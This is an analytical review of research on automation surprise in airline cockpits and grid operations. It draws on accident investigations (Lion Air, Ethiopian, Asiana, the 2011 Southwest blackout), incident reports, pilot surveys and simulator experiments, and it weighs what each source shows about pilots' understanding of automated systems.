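In Barshi and colleagues' account of the Lion Air flight from the pilots' side, the confusion began before MCAS acted. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for the whole flight. Alerts then showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. The crew raised the flaps, as they would after any takeoff, and unknowingly armed MCAS. When the nose dropped, the captain trimmed it back up and ordered the flaps partly out again, which stopped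 MCAS. The aircraft could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but they came up again and MCAS resumed.

The captain countered it 21 times with the trim switch on the control column, apparently without telling the first officer. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The crew had found two actions that worked, but did not know why either of them did. Knowing that MCAS operates only with the flaps up would have given them a reason to leave the flaps out, and given the captain something to tell the first officer at the handover. But Barshi and colleagues describe signs of severe stress from the first minute, so the crew might not have been able to recall and apply this rule with a stall warning shaking the controls.

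The Ethiopian accident suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation, because its crew had more information than the Lion Air crew. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to this kind of failure, and Barshi and colleagues write that the second crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had gone over the procedure for disabling it. Ethiopian investigators found that the pilots switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required. But at the speed they were flying, they could not turn the manual trim wheel, and their information had not prepared them for how hard it would be to move. When they turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

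Before the FAA let airlines fly the MAX again in November 2020, it required changes to the aircraft and to pilot training. The redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors instead of relying on one, acts only once each time they show too high an angle, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the column. Every MAX pilot needed ground instruction on the system and a session in a full flight simulator. The session included an MCAS activation, uncommanded stabiliser movement, and trimming by hand with the wheel. Because the aircraft was made safer at the same time, the later safety record cannot show how much the training contributed.

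### The Arizona–Southern California blackout of 2011

Grid operators also work with automation that follows written rules. On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a technician at a substation in Arizona missed a step in a switching procedure, and a 500-kilovolt line carrying power west towards San Diego tripped. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Baja California, Mexico, had lost power.

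*Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012) reports a joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. It traces how the power the line had carried moved onto weaker lines and transformers, which overloaded and tripped in turn. Two automatic schemes then worsened the outages.

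The first was a remedial action scheme built to protect a single transformer from overload on the S Line, a link between the Imperial Irrigation District and San Diego's network. The scheme tripped generators and then the S Line, which pushed even more of San Diego's demand onto the lines from the north. FERC and NERC found that the companies involved had not properly studied how the scheme would interact with other protection, and that it disconnected more equipment than was necessary for reliability.

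The second scheme was at the San Onofre nuclear plant, north of San Diego. When the current on the lines running south from the plant went above 8,000 amperes, the scheme opened those lines and cut San Diego off from the grid to the north. The isolated area had too little generation to supply itself and collapsed. Both reactors at San Onofre also shut down. Southern California Edison, which operated the plant, had not coordinated the scheme with the reactors' protection and turbine controls, so it did not realise that opening the lines would trip the reactors.

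This kind of ignorance differs from the Asiana trainee's. The owner of the separation scheme knew its rule, which fits in one sentence, but did not know what effect the rule would have in a network with many other automatic rules. An operator who knew the 8,000-ampere threshold could still have failed to foresee the loss of two reactors. For operators to foresee it, someone would have had to simulate the schemes together and teach them the result.

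FERC and NERC also found that operators lacked information about the state of the grid in those eleven minutes. The operator of the tripped line told others that it would soon be back, but had no tool to show that the voltages at its two ends were too far out of step to reconnect it. At the Imperial Irrigation District, software that simulates the loss of equipment had already predicted that losing one of two important transformers would overload the other, but the operator was not keeping that display in view. The investigation is therefore stronger evidence about missing studies, tools and monitoring than about operators' mental models, because its findings concern what companies had failed to analyse more than what individual operators believed about each scheme's logic.

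The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is only a partial parallel, because investigators focused mainly on the lack of voltage control and did not trace the blackout to operators who misunderstood an automatic scheme. According to the factual report published that October by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The two countries' automatic defence plans then shed load but could not stop the collapse. The Spanish government's investigation found that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. Operators who relied on those rules would therefore have predicted the plants' behaviour wrongly, even if they knew the rules perfectly.

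### Counts from many accidents

Some groups have reviewed many accidents together to learn how common such gaps are. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a body of industry and government specialists advising the FAA, reported in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) that inadequate knowledge of the autoflight system had contributed to over 40% of the accidents and 30% of the serious incidents it reviewed from 2001 to 2007. A year later, a US joint safety team found that automation confusion or a lack of awareness had contributed to 14 of 18 loss-of-control events.

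These figures count analysts' judgements that a factor contributed to an accident, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the accident. One accident can count under several factors, as Asiana 214 would under fatigue, monitoring and training. The 14 of 18 figure also counts gaps in knowledge and missed indications together, and Asiana's crew had both problems. The working group recommended better training and procedures for mode awareness in the near term, and fewer, simpler modes in the long run.

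A larger problem is that the reviews include only flights that went wrong. Wings Magazine reported that, after the Asiana findings, Boeing said the same autoflight system had been used for more than 55 million safe landings across several aircraft models. Many of those crews must have shared the trainee's misunderstanding, since so many 777 pilots turned out to have it. The Asiana instructor had encountered the exception on several approaches and landed each time. Surveys suggest that harmless surprises, which accident files leave out, are common.

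The accident reviews report how many accident crews had a knowledge gap but not how many crews on ordinary flights had the same gap, so they don't show how much the gap raises the risk of an accident. Suppose investigators find a gap in 40% of accident crews. The gap is strongly associated with accidents if only 10% of crews on ordinary flights have it, but there is no association if 40% of them do.

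Hindsight also affects investigators, who know how a flight ended and therefore which of the many cockpit indications mattered. Sidney Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) treats the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 as an automation surprise, and its section on hindsight comes before its section on "buggy mental models". The Boeing 737 lost speed on approach to Amsterdam in 2009 after a faulty altimeter led its autothrottle to reduce thrust to idle. For Asiana's crew, HOLD was one green word that appeared during the busiest minute of the flight. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB's figure that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, so the Asiana crew's decision to continue theirs was common, even though it looks reckless in hindsight.

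A case report also cannot establish that better training would have prevented the accident. Sumwalt quotes the NTSB's calculation that autothrottle wakeup, had it been available, would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact. No similar calculation exists for a different training course. The trainee might or might not have remembered the exception when the nose came up. To find out how often pilots remember, researchers have to train some pilots and not others, then put both groups in the same situation.

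## Incident reports and surveys: how often surprises happen and why

Accident files leave out flights on which automation surprised the crew but no accident followed. Some of those flights appear in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a database of confidential, voluntary reports that NASA runs for US aviation. Researchers learn of others only by surveying pilots, who may never have reported them.

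### What pilots report

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched ASRS for airline crews' reports from 2012 that mentioned the autopilot, autothrottle, flight management system or related equipment. Of the 558 reports they retrieved, 234 described an autoflight system doing something the pilots did not expect. They coded each of these for what triggered the event, what surprised the crew, who noticed it and how the crew recovered.

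In 149 of the 234 cases (64%), the aircraft's path or speed had changed substantially before the crew noticed. The largest group, 48 cases, involved the vertical path. In another 21, the crew caught an unexpected control movement before the aircraft had strayed far. Only ten crews reported an unexpected mode change that had not yet affected how the aircraft flew. This matches Woods and Sarter's observation that crews usually discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays.

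Trippe and Mauro could trace the trigger in 213 cases. In 140 of these (66%), the trigger was something a pilot did while operating the autoflight system, and in 24% it was apparently the autoflight system or other equipment. In 73 of the 140 cases, however, the pilots were trying to comply with an air traffic control instruction, and in about another 28 they were dealing with equipment problems. That leaves about 39 cases, fewer than one in five of the 213, that began with a pilot's mistake alone.

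Typically, a controller changes the route, a pilot makes an error reprogramming the flight management system, and the aircraft later veers off course. Fifty-five percent of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when such changes are common and pilots are busiest, compared with 13% in cruise.

A pilot who mistypes a waypoint and a pilot who misunderstands a mode both count towards the 66% as having set off the event, but only the second needs a better mental model. The figure therefore does not estimate how many surprises logic training could prevent. Some pilots understood afterwards what had happened and others did not, but Trippe and Mauro give no figures for either group. They recommend better training, arrival procedures that controllers change less often, and displays that show the predicted flight path.

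Many crews knew enough to recover without abandoning the automation. Pilots used some level of automation to recover in 110 cases and reverted to manual control in 90.

The same kinds of error still appear in newer reports. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 pilot reports to ASRS from 2017 to 2024 and found altitude violations, unstable approaches and programming errors among them. AIN (2024), describing a NASA newsletter based on ASRS reports, also reported that the most common errors were the same as in the past. Neither analysis can show whether surprises have become more or less frequent, because nobody knows how many go unreported. NASA ASRS acknowledges the statistical limits of its data and considers the narratives the main strength of the reports.

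### How often surprises happen

*Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) reports a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. On average, they experienced about three automation surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights, based on the median respondent's 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. The lower rate is calculated from the other two figures. If a pilot has three surprises a year and about one in ten has consequences, that makes 0.3 a year, or one in a little over three years. Any error in those two figures therefore carries over into the lower rate.

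The incident reports describe more serious surprises than these results do, with 64% involving a substantial change in the aircraft's path or speed, because pilots have little reason to file a report when the autopilot puzzles them for a second and then does something harmless. At the Dutch rate, 10,000 pilots would have about 30,000 surprises a year, about 3,000 of them reportable. US airlines employ several times as many pilots, so the 234 reports from 2012 must cover only a tiny fraction of that year's surprises.

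The Dutch rate has its own weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and pilots who had a surprise to describe may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also had to recall how often they had been surprised, by events that were mostly trivial.

A Brazilian survey found a similar frequency for mode confusion, a narrower kind of event. For *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022) surveyed 145 pilots, four-fifths of whom flew the Boeing 737, using questions modelled on the Dutch ones. The pilots reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions a year (margin of error 0.40), and a third reported none in the past year. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* attributes the same sample size and average to a survey by the researcher Joris Field, but the figures appear to come from this Brazilian study.

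In both countries, less experienced pilots reported more trouble. Among the Brazilians, 53% of those with over 12,000 flying hours reported no mode confusion in the past year, compared with 12% of those with under 4,000. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Mauro and colleagues that experience made no difference to how well pilots explained surprises. Perhaps experienced pilots have met the common surprises before, so they expect the behaviour without being able to explain it. A rare exception could still surprise them. They may also notice fewer of their own mistakes, which a survey cannot detect.

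De Boer and Hurts also linked surprises to more complex modes and to duty periods of over eight hours. Complexity also came up in Brazil, where 89% of the pilots surveyed named the vertical path and speed as the part of the automation most prone to mode confusion. The go-around was chosen as the most prone phase of flight by 23%, although only 2% of the surprises in Trippe and Mauro's reports happened during one. Both figures could be right, because go-arounds are rare and so produce few reports even if each one carries a high risk of confusion.

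### Complacency or sensemaking?

Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first, from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, is that pilots become complacent. They come to trust automation that works flight after flight, so they check it less, and each uneventful flight reinforces the habit. Eventually the automation does something they would have expected if they had been monitoring it. If this explanation is right, training should teach pilots to monitor the automation more closely.

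Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field proposed the second explanation, which treats surprise as part of sensemaking, or continuously fitting what one observes to what one expects. Pilots interpret the instruments through their current understanding of the situation, called a "frame". They miss small discrepancies or explain them away until one is too large to fit, and then they have to find a new frame. Watching the instruments more closely helps less in this account, because a pilot can look straight at an indication and misread it. Rankin and colleagues want crews to practise with ambiguous and conflicting information so that they get better at reinterpreting it.

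*Models of Automation Surprise* derives three predictions from each account and compares them with what pilots said about their most recent surprise:

| Question | Complacency predicts | Sensemaking predicts | Pilots' answers, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot's trust in the automation fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change; 9% a fall in the upper half of the scale |
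| How did the surprise come to light? | Through an alert or a colleague | The pilot noticed | 89% the pilot; 7% an alert; 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor situational awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation in that situation | 63% system malfunction; 24% wrong input; 19% lack of knowledge; 12% too much trust; 8% poor situational awareness |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that sensemaking fitted better on all three, but the first two results are weak evidence. A pilot with thousands of uneventful flights has good reason to keep trusting the automation after one odd moment, whether or not complacency caused it. The researchers had also asked pilots to recall the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which people say when they have noticed something themselves.

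The third result depends on whether causes are counted as a share of reasons or of surprises. Pilots could name several causes for each surprise, and they gave 315 reasons for 180 surprises. Too much trust came up 38 times, which is 12% of the reasons but 21% of the surprises. Poor situational awareness came up 25 times, or 8% of the reasons and 14% of the surprises. The 63% for system malfunction is a share of surprises, and the 24% and 19% almost certainly are too. If those two were shares of reasons, the five causes would account for about 312 of the 315 reasons, leaving only about three for the questionnaire's other options. As a share of surprises, then, too much trust (21%) was slightly more common than lack of knowledge (19%).

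De Boer and Dekker take the 63% of answers that blamed a system malfunction as a sign that those pilots had misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems are so reliable that real faults should be uncommon. But surprises are also uncommon, so even rare faults could explain many of them. If a sensor, display or autopilot malfunctioned once in 200 flights and surprised the pilot each time, those faults would explain half of all surprises at the Dutch rate.

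The incident reports partly support De Boer and Dekker, since equipment apparently triggered only 24% of the surprises that Trippe and Mauro traced. But the reports are skewed towards serious deviations, and pilots' own actions caused most of the deviations. Equipment triggered eight of the ten autopilot disconnections with a traceable cause, and such milder events may be more common in a survey. Trippe and Mauro could also rarely verify a suspected malfunction, because pilots seldom reported what the mechanics found.

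A pilot who wrongly blames the equipment may still understand how it works. For example, a pilot who enters the wrong altitude without noticing, then sees the aircraft level off too early, could well suspect a fault despite understanding every mode perfectly.

The comparison between complacency and lack of knowledge depends on how the roughly 113 malfunction answers are classified. Without them, the two causes that De Boer and Dekker count in favour of complacency have 63 mentions in total, against about 34 for lack of knowledge. If all the malfunction answers were really misunderstandings, lack of knowledge would have far more mentions than complacency. Researchers would have to check each event against maintenance records and flight data to find out how many were.

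Albano and colleagues' survey in Brazil also favours complacency over lack of knowledge as an explanation when scored the same way. It received 56 answers naming confidence in the automation or poor situational or mode awareness, 39 naming lack of knowledge about modes or systems, and only 27 naming a malfunction. But the survey asked specifically about mode confusion, and "lack of mode awareness" nearly restates the question. High workload, which fits neither explanation, tied for the most common answer.

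A single event can also involve both processes. The Asiana trainee's trust in the autothrottle probably weakened his monitoring, and the same false belief then made the falling speed harder to interpret. Logic training can correct such a belief, but the sensemaking account implies that pilots also need practice recognising when their explanation no longer fits what is happening.

When asked for the best remedy for mode confusion, 35% of the Brazilian pilots chose monitoring the mode annunciation and calling out changes, 28% chose simulator training, 23% chose classroom teaching and 14% chose better alerts.

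Techniques for staying calm seem to help less with automation surprise than with other emergencies. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 pilots at a European airline that teaches a "reset", in which pilots announce it, sit back, breathe, relax their muscles and check on the other pilot. Of these pilots, 91% had experienced startle or surprise in real operations. They rated how useful the reset would be in eight imagined situations, and automation surprise fell into the lowest-rated group.

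Lack of time explains some of the low ratings. Pilots who rated the reset as hard to apply when an aircraft goes out of control also tended to rate it as less useful there. For automation surprise, the two ratings were unrelated, so a likelier reason is that a calm pilot still has to work out what the automation is doing. Consistent with this, the 92 pilots in *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events* (Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2025) ranked automation surprises among the events with the highest mental workload, whereas bird strikes and spatial disorientation caused the most stress.

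### Who notices first?

None of the 176 Dutch pilots who answered the question, and none of the Brazilian pilots, said that air traffic control had discovered their surprise. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, controllers noticed the problem before or at the same time as the pilots in 20% of cases, and in 69% of course deviations.

Part of the difference comes from which events reach each source. Controllers can see where an aircraft is but not what its pilots expected, so they can notice a surprise only if the aircraft departs from its clearance. If one surprise in ten is serious enough to resemble the incident reports, and controllers notice a fifth of those, they would notice 2% of all surprises, or three or four of the 176 Dutch cases. The probability of their noticing none would be about 3%, so the harmlessness of most surprises probably isn't the whole explanation.

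Pilots also have more reason to file a report when a controller has caught them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to ASRS within ten days. A pilot who strays off course and corrects the error before a controller sees it has less to gain from reporting. Controllers appear in a fifth of the reports, but they may therefore notice well under a fifth of serious surprises.

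Faulty memory could widen the gap further. The Dutch pilots were recalling one event, sometimes long afterwards, and may have forgotten a controller's radio call. De Boer and Dekker concede that pilots might protect their self-esteem by remembering that they solved the problem themselves, though they consider this "slightly far-fetched". Vlaskamp and colleagues take such distortions more seriously and list hindsight and fear of losing face among the limits of their own survey. They cite a simulator study in which, after only 20 minutes, pilots could not reliably recall how startled they had been.

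The two sources may also count different moments as the discovery. *Automation Surprise* (Lacagnina, 2013) describes a Boeing 777 approaching Melbourne whose autopilot made a pitch change that the captain did not expect. The captain's reaction led to an unsafe descent. The tower controller saw that the aircraft was too low, told the crew to check their altitude and then ordered a go-around. In a survey, the captain could truthfully have said that he noticed the surprise himself, because he felt or saw the pitch change, but an analyst coding the altitude deviation would have credited the controller.

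## Simulator and questionnaire tests of what pilots understand

Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remember. In a simulator, researchers decide in advance what the automation will do, so they can check a pilot's prediction or action against the right answer. They can also give every pilot the same rare event, which might not come up in years of airline flying.

### The Boeing 737-300 experiment

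Sarter and Woods ran the best-known test of this kind, with twenty airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with computer displays. The other six were finishing their conversion course. Each pilot spent about 60 minutes flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator without motion. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer sat behind them with a sheet listing the possible responses at each point.

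Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems from their earlier research. Some were tasks, such as changing the route, and some were failures. Others were questions, such as which modes the display would show next, that the researchers asked in quiet periods.

Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing a route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering an altitude restriction for a waypoint.

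An aborted takeoff was much harder. On this aircraft, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff thrust and controls them until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. Below that speed, if a pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, they move forward again, so the pilot also has to disconnect the autothrottle.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the twenty described pulling the levers back, selecting reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the sixteen realised what they had missed, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". The other four pilots gave the correct response at once, but one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not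 know what would happen if it stayed connected.

If the twenty had been a random sample of 737 pilots, the true share who respond correctly could plausibly be between about 6% and 44%. They were volunteers, which adds uncertainty. The test also relied on what pilots said they would do, and on a real runway some of the sixteen might have felt the levers moving and held them back. Sarter and Woods doubted, however, that pilots who did not expect the movement would be ready for it.

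Pilots also had trouble predicting the mode annunciation. During the takeoff roll, the annunciation first shows that the autothrottle is setting thrust and then, at 64 knots, that the autothrottle has released the levers. Five pilots expected both indications, twelve named only one and three named neither. Only five knew the height below which the go-around mode becomes available on landing.

Another question was how to leave approach mode, in which the autopilot follows the glideslope and the localizer, a second radio beam that gives direction. A pilot might have to leave the mode quickly if a controller orders a turn to avoid another aircraft. Once the autopilot has captured both beams, three methods work: pressing the go-around buttons, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retuning a navigation radio. Three pilots knew all three methods and three knew two. Seven named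 at least one method that works and at least one that does not, and the remaining seven knew none. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would turn the mode off.

Thirteen pilots knew at least one method that worked, which is all they needed. But seven of them might have tried something useless first, when a delay would do the most harm.

Some probes produced an automation surprise. Eight pilots engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down. Later the researchers made the glideslope signal fail at about 3,000 feet, which removed the glideslope indication and the flight director bars from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

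### Inert knowledge and hidden gaps

The three pilots who recognised their omission in the aborted takeoff knew how the autothrottle behaves but did not use that knowledge until someone mentioned the autothrottle. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not apply when they are needed. Sarter and Woods counted thirteen of the twenty pilots who did not understand how the autothrottle works during takeoff, three who understood it but failed to apply that knowledge, and four who responded correctly.

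Those three pilots would probably have passed a written exam, where they could tell from a question about the autothrottle that it mattered. Pilots get no such hint in an emergency. Sarter and Woods concluded that trainers have to connect each fact to the situations in which a pilot needs it.

Many pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods call this miscalibration and suggest that normal flying helps it persist. Pilots settle on a few familiar methods and switch to simpler modes when a situation becomes complicated. This is sensible, but it means they seldom discover what they have misunderstood. Miscalibration also weakens the surveys, because pilots cannot report a gap they don't know about.

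Experience in service helped pilots on some probes. All fourteen experienced pilots could program an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, compared with one of the six converting pilots. Nine of the fourteen knew what happens if a pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, but none of the six did. Five of the six forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the fourteen. Most probes showed no major difference between the groups, although six converting pilots are too few to rule out moderate differences. These results fit Javaux's account, in which pilots learn well what they meet often.

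### Eye tracking on the Boeing 747-400

The 737 experiment could not show whether pilots who missed something on the display had failed to look at it or had looked without understanding it. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois tried to distinguish these two cases in a 2007 study. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that recorded their eye movements. They then took a test of their mental model of the automation.

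Sarter (2024) reports in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* that the pilots spent only 2.5% of their scanning time on the mode annunciation. They mostly watched what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude.

Three times during the flight, the researchers inserted a false mode annunciation, one that would not normally appear at that point. Between ten and twelve pilots looked at it each time. A pilot noticed the error on only one of those occasions.

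This was less serious than it sounds, because the false annunciations did not change how the aircraft flew. Everything else in the cockpit therefore indicated a normal flight, and ignoring the false annunciations had no adverse effect.

In another event in the same flight, the automation changed to a mode called VNAV ALT when pilots entered a new cruise altitude. In this mode the aircraft stays level at the point where it should begin its descent, unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the twenty pilots corrected the mode in time. Of the other sixteen, nine had looked at the annunciation and done nothing. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

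A more noticeable display might have helped the seven who did not look. The behavior of the nine who looked is harder to interpret. They may have read "VNAV ALT" without knowing what it implied, or their eyes may have passed over it while they were thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman accept that eye tracking cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason the researchers also asked pilots how each vertical navigation mode behaves. They concluded that gaps in understanding and poor feedback from the automation both contributed.

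Other eye-tracking studies that Sarter reviews also found that pilots pay little attention to modes. Björklund and colleagues recorded 418 mode changes in twelve simulated Boeing 737 flights, and the pilots never looked at the annunciation after about 40% of them. Diez and colleagues interrupted five pilots during simulated flights and asked what they remembered. They accurately recalled altitude, airspeed and position. They usually knew that some mode was engaged, but often didn't know which one.

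The results for single pilots may understate how attentive crews are, because two pilots share the monitoring. In Dill and Young's study of ten airline crews, at least one pilot was looking at the mode annunciation for about 12% of the flight.

Spending more time looking at an instrument does not always go with better performance, either. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, compare two studies of approaches. In one, the four pilots who flew a manual approach best had spent more time than the others looking at the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank). In the other, pilots who spent more time on attitude were more likely to continue an approach they should have abandoned. Mumaw and colleagues argue that good monitoring depends on what the pilot expects to see, because those expectations determine which instrument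 is worth checking and what counts as a wrong reading.

### A wrong descent mode

The experiments described so far required pilots to know something about the automation's logic. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested whether pilots would notice a simple mode error. Johnson and Pritchett based the error on the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

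Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They called out autopilot settings, and an experimenter acting as the second pilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter chose vertical speed mode instead of flight path angle mode, so the autopilot was set to descend at 3,200 feet per minute instead of at 3.2 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, 3.2 degrees is about 800 feet per minute, so the set descent rate was about four times too fast.

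Ten of the twelve pilots did not act before the aircraft was far below its proper path:

- One pilot noticed at once and asked for the correct mode.
- One took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet.
- Six took control only about 500 feet above the ground, when it would have been hard to avoid a crash.
- Four took no effective action, and the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

All twelve had commented on the high rate of descent. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, as if the autopilot were still in angle mode. One attributed the fast descent to that mode. Those who took manual control did so because the descent looked dangerous and planned to work out the cause later. The pilots had noticed the discrepancy but kept fitting it into their existing understanding of the situation, much as Rankin and colleagues' sensemaking account would predict.

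The experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained A320 crew would miss the error. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the windscreen that showed their flight data but not the mode. The experimenters deliberately misled them into thinking the study was about spotting the runway, which drew their eyes away from the panel where the mode appeared. Johnson and Pritchett expected a real two-pilot crew to catch the problem sooner.

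Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred in a full-mission simulation of the A320, then one of the most advanced airliners. The A320 also seemed to give pilots more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. This may be because its systems act more independently and affect one another more.

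### Explaining surprises on paper

Questionnaires remove the time pressure and the need to notice anything. Mauro and colleagues described three of five surprises to each airline pilot and asked for as many explanations of each as the pilot could think of. Of 202 completed questionnaires, 178 were usable. All 178 pilots explained the surprise about a turn after takeoff, and 89 explained each of the other four.

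An explanation was acceptable if it gave an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not describe how that cause produced the behaviour. Suggesting a fix did not count.

| What the aircraft did | Why | All explanations acceptable | Some acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the localizer after a sharp turn towards it | It approached the beam too steeply, too fast or too close to the station | 83.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
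| Continued to climb past a newly selected lower altitude | The autopilot was already in altitude capture and did not respond to the change | 49.4% | 9.0% | 41.6% |
| Climbed straight ahead after takeoff when the pilot selected a turn | The autopilot does not turn until it reaches a preset height | 48.3% | 19.7% | 32.0% |
| Kept its heading when the pilot entered a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29.2% | 12.4% | 58.4% |
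| Missed altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | Its position, speed and energy did not allow it to meet them | 21.3% | 18.0% | 60.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of correct answers as 19% to 86%, but these figures appear to be numbers of pilots, not percentages. The table shows 19 pilots out of 89 for the programmed descent and 86 out of 178 for the turn after takeoff. The correct range is 21.3% to 83.1%.

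With more lenient scoring, which gives credit for at least one acceptable explanation, the share of pilots who could explain the programmed descent rises to 39%, and the share who could explain the runway change rises to 42%.

Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to complexity. A pilot flying by hand can also overshoot the localizer, so the first scenario needs little knowledge of the automation. The two hardest scenarios depend on the flight management computer's stored data and hidden calculations. This explanation is plausible, but five scenarios are too few to separate complexity from other differences, such as how often pilots encounter each event. The instructions warned that some scenarios might not apply to a pilot's current aircraft. Blank answers counted as wrong, so some failures may reflect lack of effort.

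Captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers about 2,100, yet rank, years and flight hours had no detectable effect. But captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did. This looks like the miscalibration that Sarter and Woods described, in which confidence grows faster than understanding.

Pilots rated how much they had learned about automation from flight school, airline courses, colleagues and their own flying, and none of these ratings was associated with better explanations either. The ratings are a crude measure, and the study did not assign pilots to different courses, so the result cannot show that all training works equally well. It does suggest that no existing source reliably gave pilots the understanding these scenarios required.

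### Displays or knowledge?

Much of this evidence could point to flaws in cockpit displays. Johnson and Pritchett's pilots only had to notice that the panel showed the code for vertical speed instead of flight path angle. Six asked for more distinct annunciations, and three wanted separate selectors for the two modes. A retrofit for the A320 shows the selected vertical speed with four digits, making it harder to mistake 3,200 feet per minute for 3.2 degrees.

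Sarter and Woods also blamed the display for the slow response to the lost glideslope, because it signalled a failure by removing something. Mumaw (2021) later proposed an "interpreter display" in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*.

The questionnaire is the best evidence that displays are not the whole problem. Pilots read what had happened, had time to think, and had no indications to miss, yet most still could not explain the two hardest events. The pilots in the 737 experiment who did not know when go-around mode becomes available were also answering a question, so a missed indication does not explain their errors either.

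But poor displays may be why the pilots never learned. If the flight management computer doesn't show its calculation, a pilot who sees it miss an altitude restriction is surprised but can't see the reason, and may see the same thing happen for years without understanding it. Sarter and Woods make the general point that feedback affects both what pilots notice now and how well they correct their mental models over time.

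None of these studies can show how much each cause contributes to the problem. To measure that, researchers would need to test four groups of pilots, one for each combination of old or new displays and old or new training. The VNAV ALT result gives some reason to expect that both displays and training matter, because a brighter label would not have helped a pilot who read it without knowing what it meant, nor would teaching the meaning alone have helped one who never looked.

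Whatever their cause, the gaps are well established, because they appeared in trained airline pilots on different aircraft and with different methods. Their overall size is less certain, because the researchers picked events they expected to be difficult. A pilot who fails most of these tests may still understand nearly everything that comes up on an ordinary flight.

Like the accident reviews, the studies do not show that the gaps in pilots' understanding cause accidents. Forgetting the autothrottle matters only when a pilot has to abandon a takeoff at low speed, and the experiments do not measure how often that happens.

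The studies also do not show that airlines can close the gaps in pilots' understanding, because none compared a group given a better course with another group. Every participant had completed, or almost completed, an airline's course for the aircraft or had long experience of automated flying. The pilots' failures show that their training had not been enough. A longer or different course might have worked, or pilots might have forgotten what it taught within a year.

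### How to measure a mental model

Researchers have tested pilots' mental models in three main ways. They have asked pilots to predict, for example, which mode the display will show next, asked them to explain something the automation has already done, or created a situation that requires an intervention and observed what the pilot does.

Hutchins and Casner used a less direct method, asking pilots to judge how similar the meanings of different vertical mode annunciations are. These judgements can reveal how pilots group modes, for example whether they wrongly treat two modes as interchangeable, but not whether a pilot would act correctly.

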